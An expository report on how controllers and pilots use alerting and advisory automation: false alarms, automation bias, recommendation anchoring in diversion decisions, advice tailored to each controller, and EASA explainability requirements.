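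These figures are close to those of a real tool. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) analysed the FAA's Conflict Probe, which uses flight plans, speeds and headings to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Recorded traffic contains few conflicts because controllers resolve most of them before they happen, so FAA engineers shifted recorded flights in time to create enough for the test. They then ran the tool on about 17,000 encounters from Washington's en-route centre. With its existing settings, the tool caught about 92% of the conflicts early enough to count and had a false-alarm rate of about 8%. Roughly one alert in ten was true. The best of the new settings cut the false-alarm rate to 3.5% and raised the share of true alerts to 20%. The rates imply that about 1% of the encounters were conflicts, as in the example.

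### How far an ideal user shifts

A user should be more ready to act after an alert and less ready after silence. Before the tool responds, the odds of a conflict are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95/5, or 19, raising them to about 1 to 5. Silence divides the original odds by 19, lowering them to about 1 to 1,900.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to an experiment called *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the user's ideal threshold as

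c* = ln(β*) / d′, with β* = (1 − p)/p

where p is the probability of a conflict given what the tool has just done, and d′ is the user's own sensitivity. Multiplying the odds by 19 lowers ln(β*) by ln 19, or 2.94. A user with a d′ of 3 should therefore lower the threshold by 0.98 standard deviations after an alert and raise it by 0.98 after silence. A less sensitive user should shift further, because their own evidence deserves less weight.

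The formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If they were, this user would act on only about nine of the 59 alerts. In air traffic control, a missed conflict is far worse than a needless instruction. If it is 100 times worse, β* is 100 times smaller. The shifts stay the same size, but every threshold moves towards acting. The ideal user then acts on about 24 of the 59 alerts and dismisses 35 after looking at the traffic. This user dismisses only about one true alert in 150. A controller who takes no action on most alerts may therefore be using the tool correctly, provided that they look at the traffic each time.

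*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same measures to people who check AI-assisted work. It describes over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as thresholds set wrongly for the stakes, and warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A simulator exercise that counted only missed conflicts would have the same flaw, because a controller could get full marks by acting on every alert.

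Airliner crews have no such choice with a collision-avoidance command. They have five seconds to respond, which is too little time to gather much evidence of their own, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. The procedure in effect sets their threshold for acting so low that the command alone is enough to meet it.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Researchers who study alerts distinguish compliance, which is acting when a tool gives an alert, from reliance on silence, which is carrying on with other work when it gives none. Wickens and Colcombe used this distinction in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic alerts. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance on silence.

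An ideal user would behave much the same way. The table shows the shifts for a user with a d′ of 3 and the same base rate of 1%.

| Tool's hit rate | Tool's false-alarm rate | Alerts that are true | Threshold after an alert | Threshold after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 0.98 lower | 0.98 higher |
| 95% | 0.5% | 66% | 1.75 lower | 1.00 higher |
| 76% | 0.5% | 61% | 1.68 lower | 0.48 higher |

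Cutting a tool's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% greatly increases the weight an alert deserves as evidence of a conflict, but barely changes the weight silence deserves as evidence that there is none. If the share of conflicts the tool misses rises from 5% to 24%, silence deserves half as much weight, while the weight of an alert barely changes.

Rein and colleagues list the results of a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which students did a simulated flying task with one of two versions of an aid, each right 60% of the time. The first version caught every event but gave a false alarm 80% of the time when there was no event. It lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures, compared with having no aid. The second version gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of events. It lowered performance by one standard deviation on one measure and slightly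 raised it on the other. False alarms therefore did more damage than missed events, even though the two versions were equally reliable overall.

False alarms may not be worse than misses for every task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies that found false alarms worse used difficult detection tasks. In a 2006 experiment where both kinds of error were easy to see, they affected trust about equally. The consequences also differ, since a train that fails to detect a person can kill someone, while a false detection may only stop the train. The 2025 paper cites a 2024 fault-detection study in which an aid missed a real fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time. Together, the two errors did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. A conflict tool could do similar harm if it drew a controller's attention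 to a harmless pair of aircraft on one side of the sector while missing a conflict on the other.

### Why the pair can do worse than the better member

Two detectors give more information than one, so a user and a tool should ideally perform better together than either does alone. In practice, their performance depends on how the user settles disagreements with the tool. The next table uses the first tool above and a user who, working alone, catches 93% of conflicts and mistakes 7% of harmless aircraft pairs for conflicts. The penalty is 100 points for each missed conflict and one point for each needless instruction.

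| How the user decides | Conflicts caught, of 10 | Needless instructions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 9.3 | 67 | 133 |
| Acts on every alert and on nothing else | 9.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Acts if either the tool or the user sees a conflict | 9.97 | 113 | 116 |
| Acts only if both see one | 8.9 | 3 | 116 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 9.4 | 58 | 116 |
| Shifts the threshold ideally | 9.8 | 21 | 42 |

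Three of these rules give worse results than obeying the tool blindly, although they sound reasonable or at least harmless. A user who acts when either they or the tool detect a problem responds to the false alarms of both, and a user who acts only when both detect one misses every problem that either misses. The ideal user does much better by overruling the tool when their own evidence is strong and following the tool when that evidence is weak.

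The table overstates how well the tool and the user perform together because it treats their errors as independent, which they aren't when both work from the same faulty radar track.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how people combine their judgement with a tool's. In the first experiment, 40 people decided whether images of random blue and orange dots, split about 52 to 48, contained more blue or more orange. They worked alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results of three such experiments with seven models, including ideal weighting and the coin toss. People's performance was closest to the two least efficient models. Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was, as well as its answer, made little difference, although it gave them more information. Earlier experiments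 had found that people move their thresholds in the right direction after an alert or silence, but not far enough.

Better tools do not close the gap between people's performance and the ideal. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with a reliability of 85% or 96% improved detection and one with 60% did not, but people came closest to ideal performance with poor aids. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains that the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, and people who give an aid too little weight are already close to doing that.

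*Leaving money on the table* confirmed the pattern with 127 participants, varying both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Performance with the aid was always below ideal, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when users have most to gain from the aid. The participants were volunteers making simple judgements, without traffic to manage or a licence at risk, so the size of the loss may not carry over to controllers and pilots. But the result casts doubt on the idea that users will get the full benefit of a learned tool simply because it is more accurate than its predecessor.

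### False alerts in real control rooms

If false alarms reduce compliance, controllers who get many of them might start to ignore true alerts or respond late, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in the US, 62% of en-route conflict alerts, 44% of conflict alerts in the airspace around airports, and 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA study of real alerts, found that controllers did not respond to most of them and that many were very brief.

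Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether false alerts make controllers less responsive to true ones. They used aircraft tracks recorded around the time of 495 alerts from live operations. The alerts came from Conflict Alert, which projects an aircraft's current speed and heading and warns the controller two or three minutes before a predicted loss of separation. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as expected if they were correctly ignoring false ones. The researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly.

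Controllers had often changed an aircraft's route before the alert came, whereas in the two-detector model the tool responds first. An alert about a problem that the controller is already solving needs no response, so a count of unanswered alerts will make the controller look inattentive. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the conference version of the study, covered five facilities and also found no link between a facility's rate of false alerts and losses of separation.

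This is good evidence that experienced controllers can cope with many false alerts from a tool they know well, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. About 270 of the alerts were true, so if controllers wrongly ignored one true alert in 1,000, the sample would probably contain no such case. The centres may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in their false alerts.

The results also don't cover systems with far worse records. In West African upper airspace, experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Only two were true, so many controllers there may never have seen a true alert. Those who haven't have no way to learn what one looks like, and hardly any reason to interrupt other work for the next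 alert.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed 70% reliability as the threshold below which an imperfect aid does more harm than good. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without such an aid, and scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at that reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

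Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with stricter rules for including studies, and measured the size of each effect as well as its direction and significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies showed any harm from the aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossover to estimate. Only one study involved air traffic control, and most of the others tested people who were not experts in the task and so had more room to improve than controllers do. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers might do worse even with a tool that is right 80% or 90% of the time.

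A more basic problem with reliability as a measure is that it depends on which non-events the analyst counts. The Conflict Probe's best result at Washington was 96% when every harmless encounter without an alert counted as correct, including those between aircraft more than 20 miles apart. When none of these encounters counted, its best result was 19%. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a tool that never gave an alert would be 99% reliable. A buyer should therefore ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and for the share of alerts that are true in traffic like their own.

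### Automation bias and the conflicts that tools miss

The experiments with dots mostly show people using good aids too little. Studies in which people do several tasks at once often show them using aids too much. Checking an aid then takes time away from another task, so people rely on it instead of looking for themselves.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated free flight, where they mostly monitored the traffic. In the first experiment, an accurate conflict aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Metzger (2001), in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, a thesis based on three such simulations, reports that the controllers' eye movements could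 explain the poorer detection. One conflict is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but researchers can hardly surprise the same controllers many times, because controllers will look out for another failure after the first.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues use the term automation bias for the general tendency to use a tool's output as a shortcut instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the user overlooks a problem because the tool gave no alert. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong directive from the tool without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

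*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified cockpit task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directives for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

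Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Their low trust in the aid did not make them check it. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Students got 88.7 of the 100 events right with the aid and 83.7 without it. A machine that carried out all the aid's directives would have got 88. The students corrected nearly half of the aid's 12 errors but lost almost all of that gain by mishandling about five of the 88 events on which it was right. They had perfect gauges in front of them throughout, so a careful user could have come close to 100. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even a wrong one, so these scores slightly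 overstate how well the students did.

Professional pilots are also prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots with experience of highly computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link after the fact, so it could reflect a difference in character as much as an effect of accountability.

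### More automation, better routine and worse surprises

Metzger and Parasuraman's two experiments suggest a trade-off, in which the aid helped its users while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They compared tools by degree of automation, which is higher when a tool does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. A higher degree was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the tool failed. The harm was most likely when automation extended from analysing information to selecting actions, roughly the step from an alert to a recommended solution.

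More recent experiments qualify this. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025), 192 people had to detect conflicts in simulated air traffic. The lower-degree tool highlighted conflicts and near misses, and the person had to resolve the conflicts. The higher-degree tool resolved them itself. People had one tool or both, and the automation failed once.

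| Tools provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | (baseline) |
| Both | Resolving | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People also noticed the resolving tool's failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting still worked. This suggests that designers should keep a simple display of conflicts alongside a tool that resolves them. But the result in the bottom row goes against the usual expectation that people cope better when a simpler tool fails. Bowden and colleagues think their participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to decide where to look. An aircraft the tool had not highlighted looked safe, much as the frozen list of conflicts did in the earlier example.

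The type of failure may explain part of the difference between studies. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), users of lower-degree automation were faster to resolve the conflicts it had missed, in line with the meta-analysis. A tool that highlights most conflicts keeps its users in practice at resolving them but gives them little reason to search for the ones it misses.

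### When a tool's accuracy changes with the conditions

Most of these experiments used aids whose error rates the researchers had fixed in advance, but a learned tool's rates can vary. Suppose a tool catches 95% of conflicts in all weather, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% on a clear day to 5% in thunderstorms. At a base rate of 1%, the share of alerts that are true drops from 66% to 16%, and the ideal shift after an alert falls by almost half. Because the alerts look the same in both cases, a controller who learned the right threshold in fair weather will give too many needless instructions in the storm, when there is least time for them.

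Omissions may be harder to notice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI model given a narrow task can leave out a safety-critical signal that it would otherwise have reported, and that the user then misses it too. It describes the model and the user as two gates of attention in series. The ideal user in the earlier example catches about 70% of the conflicts that the tool misses and dismisses very few true alerts, so the pair misses about 2% of all conflicts. If the tool's good record has led the user to stop checking when it gives no alert, the pair misses more than 5%. The paper bases its claim about users on older automation research and does not test it with users of learned models.

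Both problems call for separate hit and false-alarm rates for each set of conditions, and the FAA's method of shifting recorded flights in time is one way to get them. Engineers could run each new version of a learned tool on shifted traffic before it goes into service, without waiting for controllers to encounter its errors. Storms would need special care, because a flight moved by two hours would still bend around a cloud that has since drifted away, and the tool would be tested on a combination of traffic and weather that never occurs.

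## How AI advice changes problem-solving

A recommendation goes further than an alert because it supplies a solution. The user can then skip gathering facts and comparing options, and just check whether the solution is good enough.

When an AI tool recommends a solution, the user starts from an answer and works back to the facts that might support it or rule it out. Researchers call this backward reasoning. In forward reasoning, the user starts from the facts, develops options and then chooses. Backward reasoning can save time, and it does no harm if the answer is good or the check is thorough. But the answer tends to influence what the user checks. A crew that sees a recommended airport will look up its runway and weather, and may never ask what the other airports offer. The recommendation can also act as an anchor, meaning that people stay too close to it even when they have reason to move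 away. A thorough check would guard against both problems, but the user would have to work out much of the solution independently, which takes the time that the recommendation was supposed to save.

### One diversion, two designs

An airliner is circling ten minutes from its destination, where a thunderstorm has closed the runway. The airport expects to reopen in about 20 minutes. The aircraft has 4,400 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and must land with at least 1,200 kg, so it can stay in the air for another 80 minutes. Three other airports are open.

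| Airport | Flying time | Fuel on landing, leaving now | Latest departure that fuel allows | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 3,600 kg | In 60 minutes | No airline staff |
| B | 35 minutes | 3,000 kg | In 45 minutes | Airline staff; storm due in 40 minutes |
| C | 50 minutes | 2,400 kg | In 30 minutes | Airline base; clear weather |

The first design combines these facts into a score and ranks the airports B, A, C. B ranks first because it is fairly close, has staff and still has good weather. The crew checks the runway, wind and landing fuel, finds nothing wrong and sets off. The checks were correct, but they showed only that B was acceptable at that moment. If traffic delays the flight by more than five minutes, the storm will reach B before the aircraft does.

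The second design has the same data but doesn't rank the options. It shows the limits in the table and updates them as the crew tries out ideas. When the crew enters a wait of 20 minutes, the display marks B as closed, because the flight would now arrive 15 minutes after the storm does. C is still within reach, with 1,600 kg of fuel left on landing, so the crew can wait for the destination to reopen and keep C in reserve. The ranked design suggested where to divert before the crew had considered whether to divert yet.

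A developer could fix this case by adding "wait 20 minutes" to the ranked options. The crew would then get better advice but would still find it hard to notice other options the developer had left out. However, exploring consequences is worth the effort only when there is time. A crew with smoke in the cabin needs the nearest usable runway, and a ranked list gives it in seconds.

### What pilots did with each kind of help

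*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared similar designs in a study of 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew three scenarios in a simulated Airbus A320, using one of four versions of a diversion assistant on a tablet beside them. All four versions were built around the same table of airports. The table below describes the versions and gives the main result of the third scenario.

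| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Unmarked table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Airports ranked, up to three recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Possible problems highlighted in yellow or red | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no ranking | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights | Recommendations | 3 of 8 |

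In this scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. It did not account for the other flights that would divert there and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant used only the information in its table, and they counted it as over-reliance if a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

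Only the pilots with recommendations alone did significantly worse than those with the plain table. The researchers compared each version only with the plain table, so this result does not establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, a difference between six and four could easily be chance. The pilots' reasoning more strongly supports the idea that starting from the answer made their decisions worse. Two pilots in the recommendations group avoided Hanover because of the traffic, and both had at first set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

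Anchoring may explain why the other six did not think of traffic, but they may also have assumed, despite the briefing, that the assistant had allowed for it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also shows that a display can steer people without recommending anything. Berlin, which most pilots with the plain table chose, had a slightly wet runway, and those pilots commented on this briefly or not at all. The other versions marked it in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway perfectly usable.

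Recommendations had little visible effect on choices in the other scenarios. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. The assistant recommended Casablanca, but so many pilots chose it without seeing a recommendation that the result can't show whether the assistant influenced anyone. Four other pilots, whom the researchers had consulted beforehand, had expected to go to Faro or back to Tenerife.

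After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three assisted versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, but those given recommendations decided no faster than those given continuous support. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many pilots with both had already picked out Casablanca during the cruise in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation from scratch.

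Pilots' advance preparation can easily go out of date or fail to fit the problem. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and what they knew about nearby airports was out of date. In the Hamburg scenario, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, which didn't help when the problem was a closed airport an hour ahead.

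Each pilot flew alone, so the study does not show how a two-person crew would have reasoned. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover, or might have looked at the same list and agreed. One participant compared the problem to a captain who names a favourite airport before asking the first officer for an opinion. The first officer will probably agree, so a careful captain asks an open question and lets the first officer speak first.

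An assistant could hold back its recommendation until the crew has named a choice. In studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, this delay reduced over-reliance, but users disliked it and got no help while they were thinking. Zhang's thesis proposes helping with the earlier steps and introducing any recommendation towards the end. That fits what the pilots valued. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the greatest benefit was having a lot of information in one place, while 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them and 11 did not.

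### Advice in the controller's own style

Users can also judge advice more quickly when it resembles what they would have done anyway. Controllers often have settled habits. When two aircraft are on crossing routes, one controller will usually turn one aircraft behind the other, while a colleague prefers to slow one down. An algorithm that searches for the shortest route may suggest neither, and the controller then has to work out whether the unfamiliar solution is safe. Several earlier tools for resolving conflicts failed partly because controllers would not accept their advice.

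Strategic conformance is the match between a tool's apparent way of solving a problem and the user's own. In an experiment published in 2014, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as the controllers did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers faked one with recordings. Westin (2017) describes the experiment in detail in *Strategic Conformance*.

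Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About three weeks later they worked through the same traffic again, with advice they believed was automated. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise the scenarios. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half was colleagues' different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

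Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. Conformance therefore helped, but controllers still rejected a quarter of their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them.

Either prejudice against machines or ordinary inconsistency could produce this figure. Suppose a controller facing a certain conflict turns the first aircraft 75% of the time and the second aircraft 25% of the time. If the researchers replay one of these solutions at random, the controller would now choose differently 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The controller would reject some of those differing solutions even with no view about machines.

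In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solve the same conflict four times. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent by a looser measure, whether the aircraft they moved went in front of or behind the other one. Most controllers therefore had a broadly consistent style, but a replay of one exact solution could easily fail to match it.

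In a test for prejudice, five experienced controllers were told that some of the advice they received came from a human colleague and some from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Acceptance rates can therefore overstate how much controllers agree with a tool, just as rejection rates can overstate their hostility to it.

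Lack of time may also raise acceptance. At Shannon, controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. This difference was almost as large as the difference in acceptance between their own solutions and their colleagues'. Controllers took an average of 4.7 seconds to accept a suggestion and 6.9 seconds to reject one, after which they still had to solve the conflict. Hilburn and colleagues suspected that busy controllers were not evaluating the advice fully. But the busier scenarios also contained different conflicts, so traffic may not be the only cause.

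### MAHALO

The replay experiment involved no AI. MAHALO, a later EU-funded project, set out to build a learning system that could give such advice. According to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project investigated whether developers should make automation conform to the user, make it transparent to the user, or do both. Transparency here meant how much the display showed about the reasons for a suggestion.

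*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 controllers. The analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and suggested a turn for each conflict.

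The suggestions came from three models. A personal model was based on the individual controller's habits, a group model was based on those of the participants as a whole, and an optimised model calculated a safe route with little deviation, regardless of controllers' preferences. The display had three levels of detail. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added text stating the solution and the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations of model and display in each of two conflicts.

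The results varied with the place and the conflict.

| Simulation | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Effect of the type of advice on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | None found |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | Higher as advice became less personal |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | None found |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | None found |

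Acceptance differed significantly across the nine combinations in three of the four cases, but no combination was consistently accepted most. In the first Italian conflict, controllers usually accepted the optimised advice unchanged and slightly adjusted the personal and group advice. In the second Swedish conflict, controllers tended to adjust the optimised advice. The only effect on workload was weak. Ratings differed overall, but not significantly between any two models.

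The personal advice may not have closely matched how each controller solved conflicts. The researchers had planned to train a model on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they built the personal versions by looking for patterns in six attempts at each conflict. Only the group model was trained on controllers' solutions. In the first Italian conflict, with the simplest display, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. MAHALO therefore tested strategic conformance less directly than the replays had.

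The optimised models also differed between the countries. The Italian model acted early, with a target separation of about seven nautical miles between aircraft, while the Swedish model acted late, with a target of more than ten. Controllers tended to respond better when the target was close to the distance they preferred. The researchers found this pattern by splitting the controllers into two groups after noticing that their preferences fell into clusters. With seven measures, four cases and three displays, the split produced 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven were significant, one of them in the opposite direction. Tailoring advice to each controller's preferred distance is therefore promising, but it should be tested in a new experiment.

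Transparency had no overall effect on any measure. If anything, more detail made controllers less favourable to advice. Once the display stated the target distance, controllers who preferred a different distance could see the mismatch and change the solution. The detail is therefore useful for helping controllers decide whether advice suits the traffic, even if it does not help to get the advice accepted.

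The project's own guidelines make a stronger case for personalisation than these results support. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) state that controllers are more likely to accept a system adapted to their preferences. The replay experiment supports this, but MAHALO supports it only in part. Cocchioni and colleagues also conclude that highly personal advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefits. That combination makes it easy for controllers to accept a solution without finding out why the tool chose it.

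### A tool that agrees with its user

If a tool imitates its user perfectly, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in five conflicts out of 100. An equally good adviser whose errors are unrelated to the controller's would suggest something better in nearly all of those five. A perfect imitator would suggest the controller's own poor solution each time, which would probably make the controller more confident in it.

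In every 100 conflicts, the independent adviser would also make about five poor suggestions in cases that the controller had handled well. The controller would face nine or ten disagreements in total and would be right in about half of them. Settling them takes time, and the controller could settle some of them wrongly.

Imitation can still help in a more modest way. A model of a controller's usual practice leaves out occasional lapses, so it might remind a tired controller what they would do on a good day. Its solutions are also familiar, so they take less time to recognise, and the tool could save the controller from entering them by hand. Westin sees the benefit as people's willingness to use the tool, and does not expect its solutions to be better than the controller's own. He acknowledges an ethical problem, which is that people may accept and trust a tool because its style is familiar,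 regardless of how well it performs.

To move beyond imitating controllers, Westin and colleagues suggest that a tool start with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions and gradually introduce different ones. The tool would first gain acceptance and later act more like a trainer. But controllers would have learned to trust it on conflicts where it only repeated their own ideas. That gives them no evidence about the new solutions, so each departure from their usual practice would need its own track record.

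Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that the tool look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this does no harm, and explain any recommendation that departs from them. For example, the tool might keep aircraft the controller's preferred seven miles apart but propose moving a different aircraft than the controller would, because that avoids a second conflict ten minutes later.

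Advice tailored to one person also has to suit the people they work with. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to colleagues, and a sector full of one person's unusual solutions is harder for the next person to take over. Westin considers the flight deck even less suitable for tailored advice, because airlines want pilots to follow common procedures. A cockpit assistant that learned one captain's habits could confuse a first officer who flies with a different captain the next day.

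### What an explanation has to do

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for a tool's ability to explain to its user, in a timely and usable way, how it reached a result. The next table applies EASA's main requirements for these explanations to the advice to fly to airport B.

| Requirement | What it asks for | For airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous explanation | "Storm due five minutes after landing", with no unexplained score |
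| Relevance | Information that helps the user judge the advice | The narrow margin, ahead of the runway's length |
| Abstraction | Detail suited to the user and the situation | One line at first, the full forecast on request |
| Timeliness | An explanation when the user can use it | Before the aircraft turns towards B |
| Validity | An explanation that is correct for that output | The reasons that really put B first |
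| Confidence in outputs | A warning when confidence is low or conditions are outside the design limits | The storm could arrive ten minutes early |

The information in the last row could change the crew's decision. A five-minute margin looks tight but workable until the crew learns that the forecast might be wrong by ten minutes. EASA wants developers to monitor both the tool's confidence and whether conditions are still within its design limits. It also wants users to have training and procedures for acting on these warnings, because a "low confidence" warning is little help to a crew that doesn't know how to respond.

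A learned model makes it harder to guarantee that an explanation gives the real reasons for a recommendation. Software can give a plausible reason for choosing airport B, such as its long runway, when the model ranked it first mainly because the airline has staff there. A crew that checks the runway would feel reassured about a reason that played no part in the choice.

A long explanation of AI advice takes attention that the user may need elsewhere, while a very short one may leave the user unable to judge the advice. EASA expects the right level of detail to depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system. The designer can set a default level, the user can change it beforehand, or the system can adapt it within limits fixed in the design.

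The best time for an explanation also varies. Training before a flight gives users the knowledge to interpret the system later, which EASA calls latent explainability. If an AI could lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowered gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards. Pilots then have to rely on training and procedures during the event, and the explanation can only improve later decisions.

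In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the assistant's figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A few asked how the assistant weighted its criteria. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues also question the common aim of designing decision tools mainly to calibrate trust, an aim they trace largely to controlled studies. A pilot can trust an assistant's arithmetic and still misuse a fuel figure after misunderstanding what it covers.

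EASA accepts that an explanation may reinforce trust, but MAHALO's results show that it need not. A good explanation of poor advice should lower trust. Developers who judge explanations by how many more suggestions users accept would therefore reward persuasive explanations, even when the advice is poor.

### When the user and the AI disagree

If the AI is a tool, a user who disagrees can ignore its advice and carry on, but having only the choice to accept or reject wastes useful parts of the advice. Controllers in MAHALO could change the proposed heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height instead. Those in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally appreciated this freedom, and consider it worth the slight loss when a controller makes an optimal solution worse.

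Some pilots in the diversion study edited the assistant's criteria when they disagreed with a limit or when their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations. Several relaxed the criteria until that airport appeared, then took its appearance as confirmation. This is anchoring in reverse, because the user's first idea biases the tool's answer. One pilot reconsidered after he could not get his preferred airport recommended whatever he changed. An assistant could make pilots more likely to reconsider by keeping the original ranking on the screen and showing which limits they had relaxed.

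EASA expects an AI teammate to raise disagreements without being asked. At Level 2B, it should detect when a busy user has settled on a poor plan, propose a better one and give reasons in terms of time, workload or distance flown. EASA is concerned that people under stress can fix on one solution and stop considering others. The user can accept or reject the proposal, and the AI must be able to act on a rejection. When something has failed, the AI should also share its diagnosis and take account of the user's arguments.

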